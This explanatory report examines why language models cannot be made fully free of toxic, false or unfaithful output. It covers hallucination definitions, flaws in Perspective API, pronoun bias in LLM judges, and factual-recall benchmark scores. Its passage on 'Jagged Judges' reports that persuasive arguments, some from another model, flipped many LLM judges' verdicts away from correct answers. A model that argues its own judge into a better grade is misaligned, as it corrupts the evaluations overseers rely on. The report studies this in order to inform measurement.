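# Why language models cannot be made fully free of toxic, false and unfaithful output, and what reducing each costs

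## What are toxicity, untruthfulness and unfaithfulness, and how does a model come to produce them?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots, translation services and summarisation tools run on such models. Their output can be toxic (rude or hateful), untruthful (false) or unfaithful (misreporting a document the model was told to follow). Developers can make each of these faults rarer, but they have not eliminated any of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose writing team included more than 100 independent experts, most experts agree that current systems cannot produce text free of false statements with very high reliability.

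Whether a fault could be eliminated depends on what counts as that fault. Toxicity depends on both the text and its audience. A text is untruthful if it doesn't match the world, and unfaithful if it doesn't match a source.

### What each fault is measured against

Toxicity is language that a given audience would find rude, hateful, threatening or degrading. The definition includes the audience because the same comment can drive one reader away and keep another reading. The standard tool for measuring toxicity has been Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered since 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service,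 argues that this definition treats something that depends on the reader as a property of the text. People often stay despite toxic comments, and the review cites an experiment in which users spent less time on their social media feeds after researchers removed toxic content. Toxicity also depends on who is speaking, since a slur that members of a group have reclaimed means something different when a stranger uses it. Toxicity is broader than hate speech, which targets people over protected characteristics such as religion. Swearing at a colleague, for example, can be toxic without being hateful.

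Untruthfulness is asserting something false about the world, whatever the cause. Falsehoods in a short story don't count, because the writer isn't presenting them as true. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions, which put a claim forward as true, from performative ones, which both sides know do not express the speaker's own view, such as a persuasive essay the user requested. An answer can also be accurate within a framework, as when it correctly explains what a tarot card means, whether or not tarot predicts anything.

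Unfaithfulness is departing from a source the model had instructions to follow, by adding, changing or suppressing content without saying so. The source may be an article to summarise, a sentence to translate, a table of figures or a page from a web search. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, keep "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge, and they note that some earlier researchers took the source itself as the fact, which made the two words synonyms. (Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful to the computation that actually produced its answer is a different question.)

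### Four cases where they come apart

If a newspaper wrongly reports that a bridge has collapsed, a model that summarises the article accurately is faithful to it but repeats a falsehood. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, gives an example of the reverse. A document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, a user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful to the document. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has a more realistic example, in which the context gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful. A model can avoid some of these conflicts by attributing the claim to its source, as in "The document places the Games on Mars", which is both faithful and true.

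A sentence can also be true but absent from the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election, but one model's summary correctly added that it was 2016. (The same summary also made two false additions: it called him "Zac Goldwin" and said he was seeking to be Labour's candidate.) Maynez and colleagues accept correct additions that improve the summary, but Ji and colleagues report that most researchers are wary of them because a reader who has only the source cannot check them. Under the definition above, a correct addition is unfaithful unless the model flags it as an addition.

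A remark can be both true and degrading. For example, a man might ask for help with a job application and mention that he has been out of work for six years. A reply that opens by telling him most employers will see him as a failure might well be accurate, in which case a fact-check would not catch it.

A faithful translation can be toxic, because a French insult should still be an insult in English. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the report on a large translation project, says that a general-purpose system should translate toxic language and add none that the source lacks. *ReSeTOX* (2023), which presents a method for removing toxicity that a translation system has introduced, likewise counts deleting toxicity that was in the source as a significant mistake. Softening a threat, for example, is harmful when a court has to read it in translation.

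### Hallucination, intrinsic and extrinsic

Hallucination is the popular word for fluent output that is false or unsupported. It covers both untruthfulness and unfaithfulness, because it does not specify whether the output is judged against the world or a source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term in text generation to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage that the input document does not support. As models began to answer questions without a document, the word increasingly came to mean "factually wrong".

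The summarisation researchers also divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. In an example from Ji and colleagues, an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, and a summary that dates it to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. The article also mentions that clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccines have begun, and a second summary adds that China has already started trials. That addition is extrinsic, and it may be true.

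Later authors kept both terms but changed their meanings. Three of these later works bear on whether such errors are avoidable: *HalluLens*; *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a statistical analysis from OpenAI and Georgia Tech; and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), a position paper from Google Research and Tel Aviv University.

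| Work | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Contradicts the source | The source neither supports nor contradicts it |
| Bang and colleagues | Contradicts the input or lacks support in it | Inconsistent with the training data |
| Kalai and colleagues | Contradicts the user's prompt | Contradicts the training data or external reality |
| Yona and colleagues | Contradicts the source text | False about the real world |

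These definitions differ enough that the same output can be a hallucination under one and not under another. If China had in fact started trials, the added sentence about China would be an extrinsic hallucination for Ji and colleagues, an intrinsic one for Bang and colleagues because the input does not support it, and no hallucination for Yona and colleagues. A model whose training data end in September 2023 might be asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and answer Tokyo. The answer is false, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data.

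Bang and colleagues define hallucination against the training data because facts about the world can be disputed, whereas the training data are a fixed body of text. Hallucinations and factual errors also need different remedies, since declining to answer prevents a fabrication but doesn't teach the model the correct fact. A drawback of the definition is that a conspiracy theory with support somewhere in the training data does not count as a hallucination. Outsiders also rarely know what a given model's training data contain, so Bang and colleagues have to assume that the data include Wikipedia. To test the limits of a model's knowledge, they ask about things that do not exist.

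Liu and colleagues propose to end arguments over the word "hallucination" by having everyone who uses it state a reference that fixes what is true and a rule for settling conflicts between sources of information. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under that reference and rule. In their example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the passage is the reference, but correct if the world is. The proposal does not settle which reference to choose, but it shows that a claim to have cut hallucinations by 40% conveys little unless the reference and rule are stated. A benchmark likewise measures whatever its definition counts as hallucination, so *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence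 in LLMs?* (2026) pairs a test that checks answers against retrieved documents with three from *HalluLens*.

### How a model produces text

None of these standards is part of the basic procedure by which a model learns. Developers first collect a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some of the harmful material. In pre-training, the model processes this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Weeks or months of this on thousands of specialised chips produce a base model.

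The probability that a base model gives to a whole text x, written p̂(x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Pre-training minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts. This trains the model to give high probability to the kind of text people wrote, so it learns common insults and popular errors just as it learns other common phrases. Kalai and colleagues observe that large training corpora contain many factual errors, which base models may reproduce, and prove that even error-free data would not be enough to prevent errors.

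To generate text, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose a model that has to name the capital of Australia puts 90% on Canberra and 8% on Sydney. About eight answers in a hundred will then be Sydney. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey of causes by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), lists this random selection alongside faults in the data and in training. Always taking the most likely token would prevent the Sydney answers, but it wouldn't help when the most likely token is itself wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is actually in autumn. The model had learned the format of a birthday but not the date of his.

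A base model continues text, so it is as likely to follow a question with more questions as with an answer. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example answers and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. Toxicity and truth therefore affect post-training, but indirectly, because the model learns to produce what raters preferred or what passed the check. Post-training reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But grading that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know" also rewards lucky guesses.

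A model's knowledge from training stops at some date. To supplement it, developers add retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and places the passages it finds in the model's input. This can correct what the model learned in training, but it also adds a source to which the answer can be unfaithful. The model still generates its answer token by token, from probabilities that depend on both the retrieved passage and its weights. Nothing in that step ensures that the answer follows the passage or records which words came from the passage and which from the weights.

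Separate programs called filters block harmful requests before they reach the model, or harmful text before it reaches the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore distinguishes a model (GPT-5) from a system (ChatGPT, which combines several models with web access, content processing and a chat interface). A model that sometimes generates insults may be part of a system that rarely shows them, so a claim about one may not be true of the other.

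### What "fully free" could mean

In its strictest sense, a model is fully free of a fault if no possible input would ever draw the fault out of it, including inputs that an attacker has spent months designing. A single counterexample refutes such a claim. For a model that samples in the plain way it fails almost by construction, because the function that usually produces the probabilities gives every token a value above zero. Every insult then has some chance of following every prompt, however minute. (Developers often cut off the least likely tokens before sampling, which removes this particular route.)

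In a more practical sense, a model is free of these faults if its fault rate in ordinary use stays below a threshold that someone has to choose. Even a low rate can produce many faults. At one fault per million answers, a model that gives a billion answers a day would produce a thousand faults a day. A company may accept that many clumsy jokes, but it should not accept that many wrong doses of medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current techniques do not bring failure rates down to what many high-stakes settings require.

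In the weakest sense, a model is free of faults if nobody found one on a test set. If testers drew 10,000 requests at random from ordinary use, a model with a true rate of three faults per 10,000 answers would still pass about one time in twenty. At a billion answers a day, that model would produce about 300,000 faulty answers daily. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than one in a million with the same confidence, the testers would need about three million consecutive clean answers and a judge who never overlooks a fault. Real test sets are also seldom drawn at random from ordinary use, and performance on tests before release does not reliably predict performance afterwards.

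These senses need different evidence. A proof that some input will always make a model fail shows that the model can't be free of failures on every input, but not whether the rate in ordinary use could fall to one in a billion. A perfect test score doesn't show that a model is free of failures on every input or that its failure rate in ordinary use is that low.

A program that never answers also avoids toxicity, untruthfulness and unfaithfulness. It insults nobody and asserts nothing, and openly refusing to summarise an article does not misrepresent it, although quietly leaving out a paragraph could. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that always outputs "I don't know", and a slightly more useful one that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. The second can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and outputs "I don't know" when it has no answer. Because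 such programs do not hallucinate, they reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable for language models in general. Yona and colleagues grant that a model can reach zero hallucinations by refusing whenever it is not certain, but call the result "practically useless". Refusal also always satisfies the hard constraints in Anthropic's constitution, the short list of things Claude must never do, yet Anthropic tells Claude never to regard an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

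Any claim that a fault is impossible to remove must therefore state how useful the model has to remain, measured by how many questions it must answer or how varied its text must be. Without such a condition, the silent program is a counterexample. The lower bound on errors that Kalai and colleagues prove includes a condition, since it constrains models that are calibrated in a weak sense, meaning roughly that their probabilities match the frequencies of the text they learned from. It doesn't constrain the database with its calculator, because that system's output looks nothing like ordinary text.

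## How is toxicity measured, and how much of a toxicity score is error?

To measure how often a model produces toxic text, researchers have to judge thousands or millions of outputs, far more than people can read. They leave most of this work to a toxicity classifier, a program that predicts how people would judge a text, so the classifier's errors become part of the published rate. For most of the past decade that classifier was Perspective API. Jigsaw will shut it down on 31 December 2026, and researchers are already replacing it with language models.

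### From a comment to a score

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) uses interviews and published documents to reconstruct how Jigsaw built Perspective. Crowd workers rated comments, some of them from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label per comment and trained a neural network to predict the label from the words. Workers could call a comment toxic if it was rude or if it seemed likely to drive people away, but Jigsaw's published definition requires both, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. The network therefore learned a broader concept of toxicity than the published one.

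The network gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a reader is to find it toxic, which is different from how toxic it is. An insult that everyone recognises can therefore score higher than an ambiguous threat. Calculating a toxicity rate from these scores requires a cut-off. Research on language models usually counts a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5, whereas Jigsaw recommended 0.7 for moderating websites. If three texts score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, two count as toxic at the lower cut-off and one at the higher.

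According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real forum. If the scores were exactly right on that collection, a score of 0.8 would mean odds of 4 to 1 that a comment is toxic. In a forum where one comment in 100 is toxic, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same score multiplies them by four, to 4 to 99, which is a probability of about 4%.

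A survey also found Perspective's scores too high. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) had 17,280 Americans rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Only half of the participants considered a comment toxic when Perspective put the likelihood of toxicity at 90%.

### When raters disagree

Five people rated each comment in that survey, and they gave differing ratings on 85% of the comments. Kumar and colleagues had deliberately picked many borderline comments, so ordinary text would produce less disagreement. But ratings also varied with who the raters were. Other things being equal, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of online abuse. People who had only witnessed such abuse were less likely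 than others to call a comment toxic.

Some disagreement between annotators disappears when they review their answers. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset for which annotators answered several questions about each comment, they gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Agreement rose to at least 72% on every question after they corrected their errors and marked where they accepted each other's answers as equally right. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but reasonable readings of the comment, which better instructions may not remove.

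Someone therefore has to decide how to combine the ratings. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each read the same 100 replies from a model. Ana finds three toxic, Ben finds two others toxic, and Chloe finds one more, so no two of them object to the same reply.

| Rule for combining the ratings | Result | Toxicity rate |
|---|---|---|
| A majority must call the reply toxic | 0 of 100 replies | 0% |
| Average the share of toxic votes | 6 of 300 votes | 2% |
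| One objection is enough | 6 of 100 replies | 6% |

From the same replies and votes, a developer can report zero toxicity under the first rule but must report 6% under the last. The same effect appears in real data. *Venire* (2024) describes a set of comments with five raters each, in which 29% of the individual ratings were "toxic" but a majority called only 21% of the comments toxic. Kumar and colleagues preferred the median rating to the highest because a single outlier often determined the highest. But Ana may be the only one of the three who belongs to the group that her three replies mock, and the majority rule would then discard the most relevant opinion.

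A toxicity score also depends on how many people rated the text. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), an examination of toxicity datasets, found that the number of raters varied widely between comments in the same dataset. If one rater calls a comment toxic, it scores 0.33 with three raters and 0.1 with ten. Small panels also miss uncommon reactions. If one reader in fifty would find a text toxic, there is a 94% chance that none of three randomly chosen raters will.

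Merging annotators' votes into a single label removes their disagreement from a classifier's training data. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, argue that this often makes models overconfident on the texts people disagree about. They train a model to state a confidence that reflects how divided the human votes were.

### Errors in Perspective's scores

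Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 18 critiqued Perspective and 83 tested it against other classifiers. The other 140 used it to measure toxicity when studying online discussion (50), filtering training text (29) or evaluating language models (61), so any errors in its scores carried over into their findings.

Perspective scores a text with no information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. A slur receives the same score whether a bigot posts it or someone quotes him to object. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omits, so an insult at the end of a long answer does not change its score.

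Jigsaw also retrained the network from time to time, which was reasonable, since slurs and coded language change. But it did not announce every update or let researchers keep using an older version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 web sentences that researchers use to provoke toxic continuations. With the scores published in 2020, 21,744 of the prompts counted as toxic. In February 2023, Perspective scored only 11,676 of the same prompts above the same cut-off.

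They then rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark. The toxicity rates of 13 models changed, which altered the rankings of 24, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. A new detoxification method could therefore appear to beat an older one because its outputs were scored later. Rescoring all outputs on the same day avoids this problem, but that will only be possible until Perspective shuts down at the end of December. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives February 2026 as the end of new access requests and rules out direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which record how it behaved but can't be used to score new text.

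A text's score also depends on its language. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German originals scored higher, with a median difference of 0.085. At the recommended cut-off of 0.7, a moderator would have removed ten times as many tweets in German as in English. To check whether the translation software had softened insults, they also translated Italian tweets into German and English, and got similar results. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones. A few exact values accounted for more than 10% of German scores, which suggests a fault in the network, but outsiders cannot inspect it to find the cause. Text in other languages can also score too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and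 the same insult in English scored 0.97.

These errors are hardest to detect when the same tool is used for several purposes. Developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, researchers used it to label examples for new classifiers, and it was used in benchmarks to grade the resulting systems. If Perspective wrongly scores harmless text about gay people as toxic, the filter removes that text from the training data, and the model then gets a better grade for avoiding the subject.

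According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective and academic models all performed poorly at detecting hate speech in realistic tests, but Perspective did better than the academic models. Its faults are better documented than those of competing tools because Jigsaw published far more about it than its competitors did about theirs.

### Scores after detoxification

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind drove Perspective scores close to zero and then asked people whether they agreed with the scores. They tried three methods on a base model of 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. The first removed training documents that scored above a chosen level on Perspective, and the strictest level, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. The second had the model write up to four continuations and returned the first one that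 a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none scored that low. The third, PPLM, adjusted the model's internal representations during generation to steer it away from text that a small attached classifier predicted would be toxic.

The model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

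| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| All three together | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

For the human check, Welbl and colleagues took 300 samples from each setting, with extra samples from the high scores, which had become rare. At least three people from a pool of 49 judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. The researchers averaged the votes and reweighted them to correct for the extra high-scoring samples. Agreement between raters was only fair, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Welbl and colleagues list sarcasm, quoted insults and news-style reports of violence among the texts raters disagreed on.

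Average human ratings fell along with the Perspective scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But most of the outputs that Perspective still scored as toxic from the strongly detoxified models were false alarms. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, the average Perspective score stayed around 0.85 whatever the method, while the average human rating dropped towards zero as the methods became stronger. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

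Simple arithmetic explains much of this, even if the model never learned to fool the classifier. If 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are toxic, a classifier that flags 80% of toxic outputs and 1% of harmless ones will flag 800 correctly and 90 wrongly, so about 90% of its flags are right. If detoxification leaves only 10 toxic outputs in 10,000, the same classifier will flag 8 correctly and about 100 wrongly, so about 7% of its flags are right. Developers who lowered the score further would mostly be removing harmless text.

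### Language models as judges

The usual replacement for Perspective is an LLM judge, a language model that is given a text with a question or a written policy and returns a verdict. It can consider context, and its users can write their own definition of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues warn that this lets whoever writes the prompt decide what counts as toxic, and that prompts change without notice, as Perspective did. A judge can also be prompted to rate text from the viewpoint of a particular group. Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026) tried this for eight combinations of race and gender in *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, and found no prompting method that worked best for every group and model.

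A much larger test, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026), compared LLM judges with crowd ratings on 1.25 million comments from news sites and found a serious bias. Each comment usually had four raters and counted as toxic if at least half of them called it toxic. By that standard, 7.6% of the comments were toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, answered the same question as the raters and flagged 22%. In a 5% sample of the articles, it flagged 65% of the toxic comments and 19% of the others. Because most comments were not toxic, nearly four in five of its flags were errors by the crowd's standard.

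The errors were more common in comments that used "you" and other second-person words. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd rater, judged against the majority of the others, flagged 6% and 10% of these groups, respectively. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven models in the study showed this bias to some degree.

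This created a trend that does not appear in the human ratings. Comments deeper in a thread are more likely to address someone. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that open a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. Toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's verdicts, but falls by 0.12 points according to the crowd's ratings. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person throughout the sample, Haiku's distortion fell by two thirds. Showing Haiku the comment being answered increased the distortion among replies.

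Haiku may detect rudeness that the human raters miss. Some comments that no rater found toxic are hardly polite, such as one suggesting that its target "ate lead paint chips as a child". Yue and Vance reply that the bias is just as strong among comments with no toxic vote or any other mark against them, and that people who saw the preceding comment reported no rise in toxicity with depth either. But those people were still bystanders, and the person addressed might have taken more offence. The experiment does show that changing a pronoun changes the verdict even when the comment is a friendly recommendation.

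A judge's overall agreement with human labels, the usual check, does not reveal this kind of bias, because the bias depends on where the errors fall. Yue and Vance measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They prove that a judge with a kappa of 0.9 that flags as many comments as the crowd does could produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. To correct the judge's estimate, they use human labels on a carefully chosen sample. A thousand of these labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

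The bias also appeared on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages, but not in a set of conversations between people and chatbots, so it may matter less for grading an assistant's replies than for studying online forums. A study comparing two assistants would still need to check that the judge's errors don't depend on some other difference between them, such as how directly each addresses the user.

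A judge's verdict can also change when someone challenges it. *Jagged Judges*, an August 2026 study from Meta, tested nine models on 14 judging tasks. Repeating the question, adding meaningless characters to the prompt or swapping the order of two arguments changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Ten rounds of scripted objections changed 25% to 71%, and another language model that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies changed 62% to 91%. Toxicity verdicts were among the steadier ones. Repeated mild doubt changed 19% of yes-or-no toxicity verdicts, a false claim that three reviewers disagreed changed 25%, and the model that adapted its arguments changed 69%.

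On tasks with a correct answer, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted pressure and 70% of those under the adaptive persuader were away from that answer. The study used difficult, borderline items, which raises the rates for scripted pressure, and it did not test how easily people would change their verdicts. Most judges return one verdict and receive no objections, so the 2% to 9% figure is the relevant one for routine scoring. The larger figures matter where verdicts can be appealed or where the model under evaluation can argue with the judge.

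### What a rate near zero establishes

Let p be the true share of toxic texts under whatever rule for combining raters someone has chosen. Let s be the share of toxic texts that a classifier flags, and f the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then

sp + f(1 − p).

At Haiku's error rates on news comments, a classifier would flag about 19% of a collection with no toxicity, so a high measured rate may consist largely of false alarms. A measured rate near zero means that false alarms are rare on these texts, and so is any toxicity of a kind that the classifier usually catches. But the true share of toxic texts, p, can still be substantial if the classifier catches only a small share of them, s.

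If a classifier flags none of 10,000 randomly chosen outputs, the true rate of toxic output is at most about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence, provided the classifier catches every toxic text. If it catches only 65%, as Haiku did, the limit rises to about 4.6 in 10,000, and if it catches 10%, to 30 in 10,000. Clean results set no limit on a kind of toxicity that the classifier never catches. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically missed implicit hate speech, which relies on background knowledge instead of offensive words. Detoxification probably lowers the share of toxic texts caught even further, because those that get past one classifier are likely to get past a second one trained on similar labels.

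The rate also depends on the prompts used. In the DeepMind experiment, the model that scored 0.00 without a prompt produced a high-scoring continuation in 8% of batches after toxic prompts. The 0.00 is also rounded, so the unrounded rate could be as high as one such batch in 200.

A large fall in the measured rate can still be good evidence of improvement, particularly when people confirm it, as Welbl's raters did. Showing that almost nothing toxic remains takes much more work, because people have to read outputs that the classifier passed. To show that at most one in 10,000 of these is toxic, they would have to read about 30,000 without finding a toxic one. With three raters per output, that is 90,000 judgements, and whether a single objection counted as a failure would depend on the rule used.

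## How are false and unsupported statements measured, and how often do current models make them?

Factual errors are easier to count than toxic comments when a question has one short answer, such as the year of a treaty, that someone has looked up in advance, because whether a comment is toxic can depend on who reads it. But many of the questions people ask chatbots need a longer reply with dozens of statements, and a person or a program then has to find evidence for each one. Researchers have built tests for both short answers and long replies, and the two give very different impressions of how often models make factual errors.

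### Short questions with one known answer

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version in *AA-Omniscience*. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped any that were ambiguous or too easy. One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

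Models take the test without web search or documents. The instructions tell them to answer only if confident, because a wrong answer is worse than none. A separate language model then grades each response. For the coal question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct because it lacks the requested precision, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted responses, and N their total. Jackson and colleagues calculate three scores from them:

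accuracy = c / N

net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

hallucination rate = i / (N − c)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and each wrong answer cancels a right one. The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, so it differs from the share of the model's answers that are false.

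In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which left the 3,000 that Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists for version 1.1. Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, leads the new ranking with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between those figures means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to give a correct answer to 21%, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. (Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

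The lowest hallucination rates in the ranking are far below that. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have rates of about 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. The Gemini models must have answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Their net scores can be no higher than 64, the third-highest in the ranking. If a Gemini model answered a share A of the questions correctly, its net score as a fraction would be A − 0.04(1 − A). This can't exceed 0.64, so A is at most about 65%.

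The table shows what these rates mean for 100 questions. The second row uses the highest accuracy Gemini 4 could have. The third row describes an imaginary model that answers five questions correctly and has the same hallucination rate as LFM3-1.7B.

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% |
| Gemini 4, at most | 65 | 1.4 | 33.6 | 64 | 4% |
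| Imaginary small model | 5 | 7.6 | 87.4 | −3 | 8% |
| Program that always outputs "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The small model's hallucination rate is a seventh of Fable 5.2's because it declines to answer nearly every question. When it does answer, it is wrong 60% of the time, against 13% for Fable 5.2. Another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, at one point had the lowest hallucination rate on the old set of questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a program that never answers would get a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

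A very accurate model's hallucination rate is also based on a small and unusual set of questions. For Fable 5.2, the set is the roughly 630 questions out of 3,000 that it did not answer correctly, which will include the most obscure ones and any for which the answer key is wrong. If the key were wrong on 2% of questions, a model that confidently gave the true answer to every question would be marked wrong only on those, and its hallucination rate would be 100%.

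None of this makes Fable 5.2's wrong answers an illusion. It gave a wrong answer to about one question in eight after instructions to answer only when confident, and Gemini 4's rate shows that a strong model can hold back far more often. Which of them is preferable depends on the harm a wrong answer does. The net score assumes that one wrong answer cancels one right one. If it cancelled three, Fable 5.2 would drop from 67 to 43, about level with a model that had Gemini 4's hallucination rate and knew only half the answers. (What a model loses by declining to answer is the subject of a later section.)

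Scores on this test have risen quickly. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found no model with an accuracy above 39%, and the best net score was 4.8. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's next model beat that accuracy by 14 points and reached a net score of 13. Those figures imply that it answered about 40% of the questions wrongly, which is more than four fifths of the questions it did not answer correctly. For its successor, Gemini 4, that share is one in 25. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* recorded a top accuracy of 57% on the original questions in spring 2026, and Artificial Analysis later listed 67% for Claude Fable 5.1. Removing the easy questions then lowered most models' scores, so Fable 5.2's 79% is a larger improvement than it appears.

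Models do not seem to have reached these scores by memorising the questions that Artificial Analysis has published. Across 86 models, the company found that net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points.

We still can't apply these percentages to ordinary use. The agent that wrote the questions kept those that were difficult for leading models, so most everyday questions are easier. But everyday users seldom tell a chatbot to answer only when it is confident.

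### Long answers, checked claim by claim

A long answer can't be checked against a single answer key. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) instead requires models to cite a source for every factual claim, then opens the sources to check them. The test has 950 starting questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question asks whether a witness at a mechanic's assault trial may testify that, the night before the alleged assault, the mechanic said he was leaving to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Another language model writes a follow-up question after each of the model's first two answers, so every conversation has three rounds.

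An LLM judge built on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then splits each answer into single claims, finds the cited source through a web search and reads the full text, including PDFs. SAFE, an older tool that many researchers still use, checks claims against only the snippets that a search engine displays, so it can miss evidence in a table or footnote. A claim fails if the source does not exist or does not support what the model attributed to it.

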